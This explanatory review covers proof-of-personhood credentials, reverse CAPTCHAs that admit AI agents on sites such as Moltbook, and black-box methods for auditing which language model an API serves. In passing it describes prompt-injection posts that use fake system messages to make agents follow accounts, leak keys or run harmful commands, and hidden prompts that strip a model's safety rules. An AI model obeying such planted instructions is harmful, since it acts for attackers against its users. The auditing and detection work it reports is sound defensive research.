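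### The 2026 cryptographic framework

Adler and colleagues said what a credential should achieve and left the exact security definitions to others. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues supply such definitions for uniqueness, verified attributes such as age, and unlinkability in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (2026). Following a standard method in cryptography, they describe an imaginary, perfectly honest party that does the whole job, then build a real protocol that achieves the same result without that party.

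Their framework combines two kinds of credential. A trusted authority issues the personhood credential, which attests that the holder is unique. People issue relationship credentials to one another to record that they have met or done business. Zero-knowledge proofs let holders use both without revealing who they are. For instance, a new user could show that several real people vouch for them.

Vouching alone would not stop Sybil attacks, because a person with fifty accounts could have them vouch for each other. The personhood credential prevents this by tying each account to a different person. The proofs protect users and sites if the authority has enrolled people correctly, but they can't detect an authority that has enrolled the same person twice or invented people.

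### Sold and rented credentials

Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports that sellers in China were offering World credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya, at an alleged price of $30 each. At that price, 10,000 credentials would cost $300,000, which is far too much for someone who wants to post fake restaurant reviews but not for someone who hopes to win a vote over a fund of several million dollars. *Concave is the New Linear* likewise concludes that personhood checks protect a vote only if the credentials cost more to obtain than control of the vote is worth.

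One remedy is to let sellers reclaim their identity. If a person can return to the Orb, cancel the old credential and receive a new one, a buyer can never be sure of keeping what they paid for. Adler and colleagues also recommend repeat checks, which make sales riskier by forcing a buyer to stay in touch with the original holder. But Idena had deposits and frequent repeat tests, and its members switched from selling accounts to renting them. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore regard a visible trade in stolen or purchased accounts as a sign that a system has yet to reach the harder problem.

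Limiting each credential to one account per site reduces the damage from rented credentials, though people can still rent them out. An operator who rents one credential gets one account on a forum and has to find another person to get a second. Adler and colleagues expect that without this limit there would be "authentication farms", where people pass the check repeatedly and hand each new account to a bot.

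### Coercion and exclusion

Some people may not enrol by choice. One of Idena's operators in Egypt shared video of children taking the tests, and it is unclear whether anyone paid them or whether they thought they were playing a game. An employer or a relative could also take someone to an Orb and keep the phone that holds the credential. Being able to cancel the credential later helps only if the victim knows it exists and is free to return to an Orb.

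Every method of enrolment also leaves some people out. The nearest Orb may be hundreds of kilometres away, or it may be unable to read a damaged eye. Idena's session starts at three or four in the morning in New Zealand, and its two-minute limit is hard to meet for someone who reads a screen slowly. A scheme based on state documents, such as Porcelli's proposal, excludes people who have none. His proposal relies on the identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents.

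Adler and colleagues reply that people should be able to choose between issuers that use different evidence. That would help many people whom a single method excludes, but impostors will choose the issuer with the weakest check. A site can also admit people who have no credential, perhaps with tighter limits on what a new account may do. If the limits are too tight, the credential becomes compulsory in practice.

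### Issuers, iris data and regulators

Unlinkable proofs prevent an issuer from tracking people across the web, but the issuer can still refuse or cancel a credential. Once banks, employers and social networks all require the credential, losing it could shut a person out of much of daily life. Having several issuers makes this less likely. Adler and colleagues warn that a state which issues credentials may also be able to force websites to hand over their records. Even with an unlinkable credential, sites can still recognise a visitor by their browser or email address.

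Iris data raises a harder problem because people can't change their eyes after a leak. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, World responded by keeping an iris code instead of the image, unless the person agreed to have the image stored. A thief who had only the code could not use the credential, which requires the private key. But the code has to remain recognisable so that World can check whether someone has already enrolled. World therefore can't delete every trace of a person who asks to leave without making it possible for them to enrol again as someone new.

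BlockEden.xyz, a blockchain company's blog, lists bans on World in Spain and Portugal and cease-and-desist orders in the Philippines. The Spanish and Portuguese bans were temporary. Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, ordered World's developer in March 2024 to stop collecting personal data there for up to three months, after complaints that the company informed people poorly, scanned minors and did not let people withdraw consent. Portugal's authority, the CNPD, imposed a 90-day suspension later that month on similar grounds.

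In December 2024, the Bavarian data protection authority, which supervised World for the EU, ordered the company to introduce a deletion procedure that complied with EU law and to erase some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World said it would appeal. The dispute was about consent and deletion, and none of these three authorities assessed how well the Orb distinguishes one person from another.

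### Lending a credential to an AI agent

In March 2026 World released a test version of AgentKit, a developer toolkit that lets a verified person lend their World ID to an AI agent. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, the person authorises the agent cryptographically so that it can prove it is backed by a unique human. AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare.

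Agents need to rely on a human's identity because they have no equivalent of their own. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, so a thousand apparently independent agents may all belong to one person. No scan or puzzle could establish that an agent is unique.

Suppose a site offers one free trial per customer and an AI agent applies using a person's World ID. The site learns that a verified person has authorised the agent, and it can refuse a second agent from the same person. It does not learn the person's name, whether they are watching, or whether they asked for this particular trial. It also does not learn which AI model the agent runs on or which company operates it, though an operator's signature on the agent's requests could identify the company.

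Singal (2026) reported in October, in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, that World had launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and agent verification. EconoTimes reported that month that World had also outlined further checks for agents acting on someone's behalf.

Lending also makes renting harder to spot. Before AgentKit, a site that noticed a program using a World ID had some reason to suspect that the ID's owner had sold or rented it. Now the program may be working for the owner or for someone who pays the owner a few dollars a month, and the proof looks the same in both cases.

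## Timed tests meant to admit AI agents and keep people out

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026 with no way to check that its members were agents, and people were soon posting as bots. Several developers responded with reverse CAPTCHAs, which set tasks meant to be easy for software and hard for people. aCAPTCHA, the most carefully designed of them, would probably stop a person working alone, although its designers did not test it on people. It does not stop a person who has an AI agent answer the questions.

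### People posting as agents on Moltbook

A screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's blog shows how Moltbook sign-up first worked. The owner sent an agent a link to the instructions, the agent registered and sent back a claim link, and the owner posted a tweet to confirm ownership. The tweet showed who owned the account, but not whether software was writing the posts.

The security company Wiz soon discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says that the database held every agent's login token, so anyone could have posted as any agent until Moltbook fixed the flaw. The database also listed only about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. According to Fortune (2026), Wiz's Gal Nagli said there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post.

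One of the site's best-known posts called for private spaces where bots could talk without people watching. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared it. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a person posing as a bot had written the post.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how common human involvement was on Moltbook. Agents there typically ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every four hours or more to read and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post fairly regularly, whereas a person can prompt one at any time. For 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Evenly spaced posts give a score close to 0, and completely random timing gives a score of about 1. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts below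 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as influenced by people. None of six widely spread themes, such as talk of AI consciousness, had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

These percentages depend on where Li drew the lines. An unprompted agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions would score about 0.7 and fall into the unclear middle group. A person's script that posts on a fixed schedule would count as autonomous. A 44-hour shutdown in early February gives the method some support. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, well above the usual share of such accounts. Their owners were evidently paying attention, though they may not have written the posts.

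Some research has assumed that the site's membership rule was followed. Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and described the site as "exclusively populated by AI agents". *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that the study did not check whether every account was non-human.

10a Labs (2026) reports in *When Agents Talk* that Moltbook added a CAPTCHA for agents in early February. A few days earlier, two accounts that probably had the same operator published 7,179 spam posts, about 5,000 of them in one minute. According to a copy of Moltbook's instructions on skills.cat, an agent may have to solve a maths problem before its comment appears, but trusted agents are exempt. 10a Labs says a person can pass the CAPTCHA by hand or with a language model.

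### Puzzles that a short script can solve

Developers outside Moltbook were building similar tests. newtro's *MoltBotcha* says it was built partly because sites like Moltbook claimed to be for AI only but did nothing to enforce it. The developer wanted to stop people from passing scripts off as agents. Another project, *BOTCHA*, claims to verify that visitors are AI agents and not humans.

Xu and colleagues examined five tests of this kind and found that most set fixed calculations, such as listing prime numbers or decoding a string of text. They argue that a ten-line script could solve any of the five without reasoning. A correct answer therefore shows that the visitor is using a program, which may be the kind of script newtro wanted to keep out.

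A very short time limit can make this worse. Clawptcha's *The Anti Human Solution* requires an answer within 100 milliseconds and advertises pass rates of 99.97% for bots and 0.01% for humans. The agent in the aCAPTCHA trial typically needed about 7 seconds to read a text and answer a question about it. An agent that had to consult a language model would be too slow for Clawptcha unless it ran its own script, so the test favours scripts over the agents it is meant to admit.

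Other developers used garbled language instead of pure calculation. Browser Use, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, once offered agents a sign-up test that Secilmis describes in *Prove You Are a Robot*. The test was a maths problem with its numbers spelled out in a randomly chosen language and symbols and capital letters scattered through the text. The software library *agentproof* also hides its instructions in garbled text, and its developers claim only that it tests for abilities like those of a language model.

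Such a puzzle is harder for a fixed script, but a person with a chatbot may solve it easily. Genuine agents can also fail. In *Prove you are a robot*, an online discussion of the Browser Use test, one commenter said the test had sent a model into an endless loop. By August 2026 Browser Use had retired the test, and it now advises most customers to create an ordinary access key and give it to their agent.

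### How aCAPTCHA defines and tests an agent

Xu and colleagues, who proposed aCAPTCHA in March 2026, define an agent by what it can do within a time limit, because a website cannot see how a visitor works internally. They test action, reasoning and memory. In their web version, action means sending requests to a site, reasoning means understanding a technical text, and memory means using information from earlier rounds.

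| Class | Abilities shown within the time limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human | None | A person who reads the text at normal speed |
| Script | Some, but not all three | A program that follows fixed rules |
| Agent | All three | A language model that can use tools and remember earlier steps |

People have all three abilities, but the researchers assume that people cannot use them fast enough. A program that only forwards text to a language model counts as a script because it cannot act on the answer. If a developer adds the missing abilities, it counts as an agent.

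A session has three rounds, each with a text and a question. In one example, a laboratory report describes unusual readings for five enzymes. Four of the readings have innocent explanations or do not recur, and an early note names the wrong enzyme as the anomalous one. The visitor must identify which anomaly persisted when the laboratory repeated the test. Later texts refer to earlier findings only indirectly, for instance as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", so the visitor has to remember the previous answer. To pass, it must answer all three questions correctly, each within 15 seconds.

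The prototype had 20 sets of texts in five fields, including food safety and financial markets. Each set had three parts with three possible questions each, which gives 20 × 3³ = 540 different sessions. These sessions draw on only 180 questions, so if the collection leaked, an impostor would need at most 180 stored answers. A site would therefore have to replace the texts regularly, as the researchers recommend.

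Xu and colleagues' proof that aCAPTCHA is secure adds little because its conclusion restates its assumption. They assume that anything lacking one of the three abilities will rarely solve the challenge in time, then conclude that it will rarely pass the test. But passing the test means solving the challenge in time. The 2003 definition of CAPTCHA avoids this circularity by requiring a reduction to a separate hard problem.

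### Results for one agent

The researchers tested one agent, Claude Code running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in 20 sessions. They gave it a description of the task and the address of the test, but no special software. Its median time over 47 recorded rounds was 7.1 seconds, less than half the limit. In 18 of the 20 sessions, it finished every round that took place in time.

That 90% pass rate measures only speed. Each session had up to three rounds but ended at the agent's first wrong answer, and the 20 sessions produced 47 rounds instead of the full 60. If every session recorded at least one round, at most 13 reached the third. The agent therefore passed at most 65% of the sessions, and the test falsely rejected it in at least 35%. These counts do not support Xu and colleagues' description of the agent as completing the test reliably.

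The same model that powered the agent wrote the texts and questions. Other models might interpret an ambiguous question differently and do worse. The researchers acknowledge that models with slower connections or less computing power might also miss the time limit. They did not report trials with scripts, so the claim that scripts would fail is based on the design of the questions.

### Calculated times for people

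No person took the test. Xu and colleagues calculated a minimum time for people from published research on reading, reaction and typing:

T ≥ L/5.0 + 0.35 + A/0.9

T is the time in seconds, and L and A are the lengths of the text and the answer in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. An average text in the collection has 682 tokens and takes about 136 seconds to read. Adding 0.35 seconds to choose an answer and 11 seconds to type ten tokens gives about 148 seconds a round, or 444 seconds for a full session.

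The researchers call 148 seconds a strict lower bound, but they calculated it for an average reader and a text of average length. For the shortest text in the collection, with 352 tokens, the same formula gives only about 82 seconds. A fast reader with a short answer to type would need less.

Even so, a person would have to read about 2,000 words a minute to finish the average text in 15 seconds, more than eight times the average reading speed of 238. Guessing would work better, since a random pick from the five enzymes would be right one time in five, although three such guesses in a row would all be right less than 1% of the time.

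Xu and colleagues also simulated 500 attempts by people, allowing for slower reading of technical prose and extra time to reread and decide. The median time was about 250 seconds a round. Because the researchers chose these delays, the simulation cannot confirm that the delays are realistic, and they recommend a trial with human volunteers. Such a trial could also show how often people find an answer by skimming.

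The researchers estimate that any limit between 16 and 89 seconds would admit more than 95% of agents and fewer than 5% of people. These estimates account for speed but not for whether the answers are correct. A site could therefore set the limit well above 15 seconds to avoid rejecting slower agents, and unaided people would probably still fail.

### A person with an AI agent

Xu and colleagues expect aCAPTCHA to get stronger as AI improves, unlike an ordinary CAPTCHA, which gets weaker. They argue that models will read and answer faster while human reading speed stays about the same. This is probably right for a person working alone.

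A person who relays the questions to an AI agent doesn't need to read faster. The researchers reply that any step the person performs will take too much time, and that if the AI completes the whole task within the limit, the test has correctly admitted an agent.

That is true by their definitions, but it does not solve Moltbook's problem. A person can have a real agent take the test and then tell it what to post, so that the person's own words appear to be the agent's. Better AI makes this easier, because more people will have an agent that can pass the test.

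Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* points out that people can always ask their AI to post for them. Their instructions might range from "Post about whatever you want" to a finished text for the agent to copy. The blog adds that too many comments appeared too quickly for people to have supplied every one word for word. A timed test shows that an agent took part but not who directs it, because an agent that chooses what to post would get the same result as one that copies its owner's text.

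Testing every post would not change this, since the agent could solve each challenge and still publish its owner's words. A test at sign-up would not limit the number of accounts either, because an owner with 88 agents could have all of them pass.

There may be no clear line between an agent's own posts and its owner's. 10a Labs explains that owners write files setting out an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) calls even the posts by real bots "more puppetry than autonomy".

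For some purposes, who is responsible for an agent matters more than whether a post came from an agent or a person. 10a Labs found Moltbook posts meant to steal access keys or persuade agents to run harmful commands, and it argues that these are equally dangerous whether a person or an agent posts them. A site that wants to trace and ban the culprit needs to know who owns the account.

In March 2026 Meta agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which Meta executive Vishal Shah praised Moltbook as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry can identify an agent's owner without showing who writes the posts. Web Bot Auth, a system of signed web requests, can similarly identify an agent's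 operator.

### Agents testing one another

Two agents that meet online may want to check each other before sharing information or dividing up a task. Xu and colleagues propose public instructions that any agent could follow to act as the verifier. The verifier writes a new technical text with a question, sends it to the other agent, and checks the answer and the time taken. If both agents have the instructions, they can test each other at once without a central authority. The researchers say publishing the instructions is safe because every challenge is new.

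Suppose a shopping agent tests a bookseller's agent before placing an order. A correct and timely answer shows that the seller's side can quickly understand an unfamiliar text, but not which model answered, what instructions it follows or whether the seller is honest. The test would therefore admit a fraudster with a good agent and reject an honest bookseller who typed the replies by hand.

The shopping agent also cannot be sure that its counterpart produced the answer. An intermediary could relay each agent's challenge to the other, and both agents would pass. Xu and colleagues suggest adding an identity protocol after the test, which would help an agent recognise the same counterpart later.

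The verifier writes both the question and the expected answer, so an error in its reasoning could also cause it to reject a counterpart that answered correctly. The researchers recommend having a language model answer each question separately and discarding any question where the answers differ. That should remove some bad questions, but two runs of the same model may make the same mistake. The paper describes the mutual version but reports no trial of it.

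MoltCaptcha is a similar tool. An automated review on ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for agents, sensibly advises users to treat MoltCaptcha's results as "playful or advisory", not as proof of identity or security.

Taking the test could also expose an agent to attack, because the agent has to closely read a long text from a stranger. 10a Labs classified 3,378 Moltbook posts as malicious, and some used fake system messages to instruct agents to follow or promote an account. A hostile tester could hide similar instructions in a challenge.

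## Checking which language model an API is serving

Two AI agents that test each other cannot tell which model wrote the answers, and neither can a developer who pays to use a model through an endpoint, the network address where a provider answers requests. An auditor can check the provider's claim by asking the endpoint questions and comparing its answers with the genuine model's. One such audit, costing less than a dollar, caught every swap for a cheaper or similarly priced model that its designers tried. Audits are much less reliable at detecting a compressed copy of the right model, or a provider that substitutes another model only some of the time.

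### What a provider might serve instead

Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by answering with a smaller one. It can also quantize the advertised model, storing its numbers with less precision so that it needs less memory. Some possible changes affect safety as well as quality, such as training the model further on harmful material or adding a hidden system prompt (instructions that the model receives before the user's message).

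A provider can give buyers a different model from the one they paid for without intending fraud. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider may send requests to a related model because the advertised one is overloaded.

Asking a model what it is does not reliably show which model an API is serving. Cai and colleagues asked four models and their compressed versions to identify themselves, 500 times each. The models could name their family and developer, but they correctly stated their size or compression less than 5% of the time. A compressed copy gives the same name as the original, so the name cannot distinguish them. The researchers also gave three models from other companies a system prompt that identified them as Llama, made by Meta. The models then identified themselves correctly much less often, although some contradicted the prompt.

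### Evidence from resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models*, which found the large gap in medical accuracy between official and resold access, examined services that resell well-known models without documenting where they get them. Many of their customers live in places where official access is expensive or unavailable. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, so scientists can also publish results about the wrong model if a service swaps it.

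Between September and December 2025, researchers used LLMmap to check eight models at each of three resellers. The tool sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised.

Some of these mismatches look more like fraud than others. Four endpoints matched a model from a different company, including two sold as GPT-5 that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The other seven matched a model related to the advertised one. In two of those seven cases, the matched model was more expensive than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a cheating seller would have little reason to make that substitution.

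The count also depends on how often LLMmap is wrong. In a controlled trial, the same researchers found that it wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. But when Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested it in *KBF*, it wrongly flagged five of 16 genuine models, or 31%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would be expected to fail by chance, compared with seven or eight at 31%. The two teams set the tool up differently, and it correctly identified all eight official endpoints in the reseller study, so the lower rate is probably closer to the truth in that study.

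*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a test that compares the text of many answers from two sources. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that 11 of the 31 commercial Llama endpoints checked in that work gave answers inconsistent with the published model. The reseller study applied the same test and found statistically different answers in most of its comparisons.

### How repeated answers identify a model

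Suppose an auditor repeatedly asks an API to name a colour. The advertised model answers "blue" 30% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 10% of the time. In 100 requests, the advertised model gives about 30 blues, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. The substitute gives about 10, which is more than four standard deviations below 30, so the advertised model would hardly ever produce such a low count by chance.

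If the provider sends only a fifth of its requests to the substitute, the share of blues becomes 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, so the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to four. As with repeated CAPTCHA rounds, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the auditor needs 25 times as many, or 2,500.

Large samples also detect harmless differences. If an honest provider's settings lower the share of blues from 30% to 26%, an audit with 2,500 samples will flag that provider as readily as the cheat. An auditor therefore needs to know how much the genuine service varies, as well as how much chance alone would change the result.

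### Detecting compressed copies

Cai and colleagues tested existing checks against providers that try to hide a substitution. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed copy, using 10,000 answers from each. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Classifiers of the same kind had reached about 98% accuracy when the answers came from entirely different models.

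Benchmark scores did little to distinguish a model from its compressed copy. Llama 3 70B solved 88.4% of a set of school maths problems and its compressed copy solved 87.5%, a smaller difference than the normal variation between runs. Model equality testing detected compression less than 20% of the time in smaller models. It did better with larger ones, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, its detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

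Checking for identical answers does not work, even when the model is set to always choose the most likely next word. Across 100 questions, Cai and colleagues never got exactly the same output from commercial services as from their own copy of the model, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

The strongest software check compared log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the model's probability for each word or part of a word. This comparison can reveal compression, but the auditor needs a copy of the model, and the provider can decline to supply the log probabilities.

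Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a more sensitive test that needs only text from the endpoint. They describe it in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the endpoint a question from a collection of real user conversations and collects one answer.
2. The auditor's own copy of the advertised model answers the same question 100 times.
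3. Software scores every answer by how unexpected its words are to the genuine model, and notes where the endpoint's answer ranks among the other 100.
4. The auditor repeats this with 100 questions and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread.

If the endpoint runs the same model, each of its answers is equally likely to get any rank. Ranks that bunch together suggest a different model. The threshold is set so that about 5% of endpoints running the same model fail.

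Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every possible share of substituted requests, from none to all. For strong compression, to four bits per number, their test averaged 39% for Gemma, 64% for Llama and 59% for Mistral, while model equality testing averaged 21%, 63% and 50%. For milder compression, to eight bits, their test averaged only 5% to 13%. Hidden prompts designed to disable a model's safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 86% to 90%.

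The test therefore works best where a buyer has the most to lose, but a provider could compress a model slightly with little risk of being caught. It also cannot check GPT, Claude or Gemini models, because outside auditors have no copies to run.

### Obscure facts and repeated mistakes

Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, can audit such models because it needs only text from the official service and the suspected one. It asks about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Nearly every model knows the boiling point of water, and a model asked about a sufficiently obscure compound will guess differently each time. KBF uses questions between these extremes, which one model answers the same way every time while others answer differently. A repeated mistake is as useful as a correct answer because the auditor compares the endpoint's answers with the genuine model's, not with the correct answers.

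The auditor asks the official model to propose such facts, for example the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and keeps those on which its answers are stable. The auditor then repeats all the questions about these facts to measure how often the model contradicts its earlier answers. Claude Opus 4.6 contradicted itself on 4.3% of 681 questions. The audit allows some margin for error in that figure, then flags an endpoint if it disagrees with the official model too often for chance to explain. At one reseller, the endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed on 47.9% of questions.

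In tests on 16 models, KBF flagged all 155 substitutions that Fang and colleagues counted as economically relevant, meaning that the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms when the researchers retested the 16 genuine models, or in 28 further retests in September 2026 that included newer models. However, zero false alarms in 44 independent trials would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 7%. One audit cost $0.24 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

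Detecting partial substitution was harder. The researchers simulated it by mixing stored answers from two models and asking each question twice. KBF detected the mixture 95% of the time once a budget substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A substitute of a similar class to the original had to handle 22% to 55% of requests to be detected at the same rate.

The researchers also audited 42 endpoints at eleven resellers and flagged 12. Ten of those were sold as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the most expensive models in the audit. Seven resellers offered Opus at two prices. The cheaper version failed at five of them, and the more expensive version failed at one. Paying more still does not reliably protect buyers, because price did not predict how much accuracy they lost in the earlier reseller study.

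### One-word answers

Bruckner's test is closer to the colours example. Bruckner prompts a model for a single word or number, such as a random number between 1 and 100. In 30 attempts, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5's most common answer was 47 and Llama 3.3's was 53. Bruckner ran ten such tasks on 165 models in four languages for less than $35 in total.

Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare two sets of answers. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. An endpoint passes if its average divergence from the advertised model is below a threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the false acceptance and false rejection rates were both 7.3% with about 600 answers and both 10.6% with about 120.

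These rates would probably be higher in a typical audit of a reseller. Bruckner calculated them by splitting each model's answers in half, so both halves came from the same mix of providers. When the comparison was between different providers of the same model, as it is when a buyer compares a reseller with the official service, the test's AUC fell from 97.1% to 88.0%.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a similar signal in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* Their audit repeats five simple multiple-choice questions for a total of 250 requests, which cost at most five cents for the models they priced. It produces a p-value, the probability that an endpoint serving the claimed model would look at least as different by chance. They report high detection rates across 240 complete substitutions among 16 models.

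### Honest changes and attempts to pass

An audit can show that an endpoint differs from the genuine model, but not why. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, a service left out the space at the start of each answer. Model equality testing, which compares text character by character, flagged the service every time. After the researchers restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

Official services change too. Fang and colleagues retested 11 endpoints after 179 days and found that ten still matched their original answers. The eleventh, GLM-5, disagreed with its earlier answers on 16.5% of questions, up from 4.2%. An auditor who had kept the old answers could have accused an honest GLM-5 reseller of serving a different model. Auditors can avoid this mistake by retesting the official service during each audit.

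Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that offered the same model. Ten of these pairs differed more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner does not treat this as proof of fraud, because updated weights or openly permitted compression could also cause such differences.

A provider that wants to deceive auditors can relay any test questions it recognises to the genuine model and use the substitute for everyone else. The audit then measures only how the provider treats auditors. Taking 25 times as many samples will not help, because that calculation assumes the provider handles test questions like any others. Well-known benchmarks and questions about a model's name are especially easy to recognise.

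The main methods make different assumptions about what a provider will do:

| Work | What the auditor needs besides the endpoint's text | Questions per audit | Provider assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Genuine answers for most checks, and log probabilities for the strongest | Varies | Compresses or mixes models, recognises known tests or withholds data |
| Zhu and colleagues | A local copy of the model | 100 | Mixes models but does not know the method |
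| Fang and colleagues | Answers from the official service | 105 to 681 in the main tests, up to ten per request | May know the method but cannot reliably recognise new questions |
| Bruckner | Answers from a trusted service | About 120 to 600 | May recognise published questions but does not imitate the model |

Designers try to make their questions look ordinary and easy to replace. Fang and colleagues tested four other formats, including everyday questions sent one at a time. Each format caught all ten substitutions and raised no false alarms in five honest trials. Bruckner also expects auditors to reword the questions but has not tested the effect on results. Zhu and colleagues did not test a provider that knows their method. Most published error rates therefore apply to providers that are not trying to recognise the audit.

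Cai and colleagues concluded that no software check available in 2025 could reliably expose a provider determined to hide which model it was serving, and considered attested hardware the most robust alternative. A model's owner can also plant secret test questions during training, but an outside auditor cannot.

Even an endpoint that runs the right model can perform poorly. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, the endpoints sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash matched that model at all three resellers, yet these were the endpoints whose medical accuracy collapsed. The researchers suggest that the resellers reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) treats reasoning effort as something to audit separately.

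### System prompts, tools and agent software

Many honest services add their own instructions to a model, such as telling it to act as a customer support assistant. Fang and colleagues tested five models with six combinations of system prompt, randomness setting and added documents. KBF raised no false alarms in these 30 trials, while four other tools raised between six and 29. KBF failed in a separate test, where a system prompt asking for approximate answers made Kimi K2 disagree with its usual answers 20% of the time. Miao and colleagues also found that changed settings could make their audit reject the right model.

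A regulator may need to detect a changed setting, because a new system prompt can make a safe model harmful. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) therefore try to identify a model together with its configuration. They ask the model to write a random sequence of two words, such as "car" and "sun", because models are bad at producing random sequences and each configuration deviates from randomness in its own way. They then calculate 57 statistics from the sequence, many of which come from a set of tests that NIST published for random number generators.

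With 32 requests, FLIPS identified the right configuration about 77% of the time from 237 variations on 25 models. It rarely mistook one underlying model for another, and most of its errors were between versions of the same model with different system prompts or levels of compression. Higher temperature settings make a model's answers vary more, and accuracy fell from 98% at a temperature of 0.4 to 72% at 1.0.

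FLIPS was much worse at recognising that a configuration was new. When a tenth of the configurations were missing from its reference collection, it flagged 41% of the samples from those configurations as new, and 23% of its flags were right. A regulator could use it to confirm that a company is still running an approved configuration, but would often miss a change to an unfamiliar one. Richardeau and colleagues assume the provider is honest and compare their fingerprints to licence plates, which are useful even though criminals can forge them.

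Police investigating scam chatbots have to identify the model without being told which one to expect. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (June 2026) trained classifiers that identified the underlying model with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. Identifying the model could lead investigators to the company that makes it.

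White and colleagues also tested whether the software could tell if two chatbots shared a system prompt it had never seen. A match could link separate scams to one group. The AUC was 76.8%, rising to 94.3% with 50 conversations from each chatbot. Like the FLIPS results, this suggests that a system prompt can be detected, but less easily than the model itself.

Fang and colleagues sent their questions through Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, agent software that adds long instructions of its own. All four combinations of model and software passed. The answers differed from the genuine model's on 0.45% of questions in one Claude Code session and on about 5% in the two OpenClaw sessions.

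Tools could also complicate these tests, since an agent that searches the web can look up an obscure boiling point, and one that runs code can produce a truly random sequence. Fang and colleagues would want the audit to flag an endpoint that secretly looks up facts, because they regard it as a different service from the one advertised. Richardeau and colleagues note that a truly random sequence would also stand out, since models rarely produce one unaided.

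### Better models and models that copy one another

An audit depends on the difference between the advertised model and its substitute, so better models are not necessarily harder to tell apart. KBF missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which the substitute was more expensive than the advertised model. In ten of those misses, the advertised model was GPT-4.1-nano, and stronger models could reproduce many of its answers. GPT-4.1-nano, however, disagreed with the flagship models' answers on at least 72% of their questions.

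If cheap models learn more facts, auditors will need more obscure questions. Such questions were still available in September 2026, when Fang and colleagues found 538 usable ones for GPT-6 Astra, which gave inconsistent answers to only 1.5% of them. Tests based on random choices may be more vulnerable, since a model could learn to choose more evenly. Richardeau and colleagues suggest moving to harder random tasks if that happens. Bruckner's test is also limited because it leaves out models that always reason before answering.

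Models with shared ancestry can be hard to tell apart. Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Bruckner found that its answers matched an open Qwen model's as closely as two samples from a single model usually match each other. Cogito v2.1, whose developers started from a DeepSeek model, also gave answers closest to those of three DeepSeek models. But further training can hide a model's origin. One Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 gave answers more like Qwen's than any Llama model's.

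There is less evidence about distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a sufficiently faithful copy could pass both of the study's tests. Bruckner argues that matching a model on all everyday questions would be almost the same as running it, which would remove most of the savings from using a copy.

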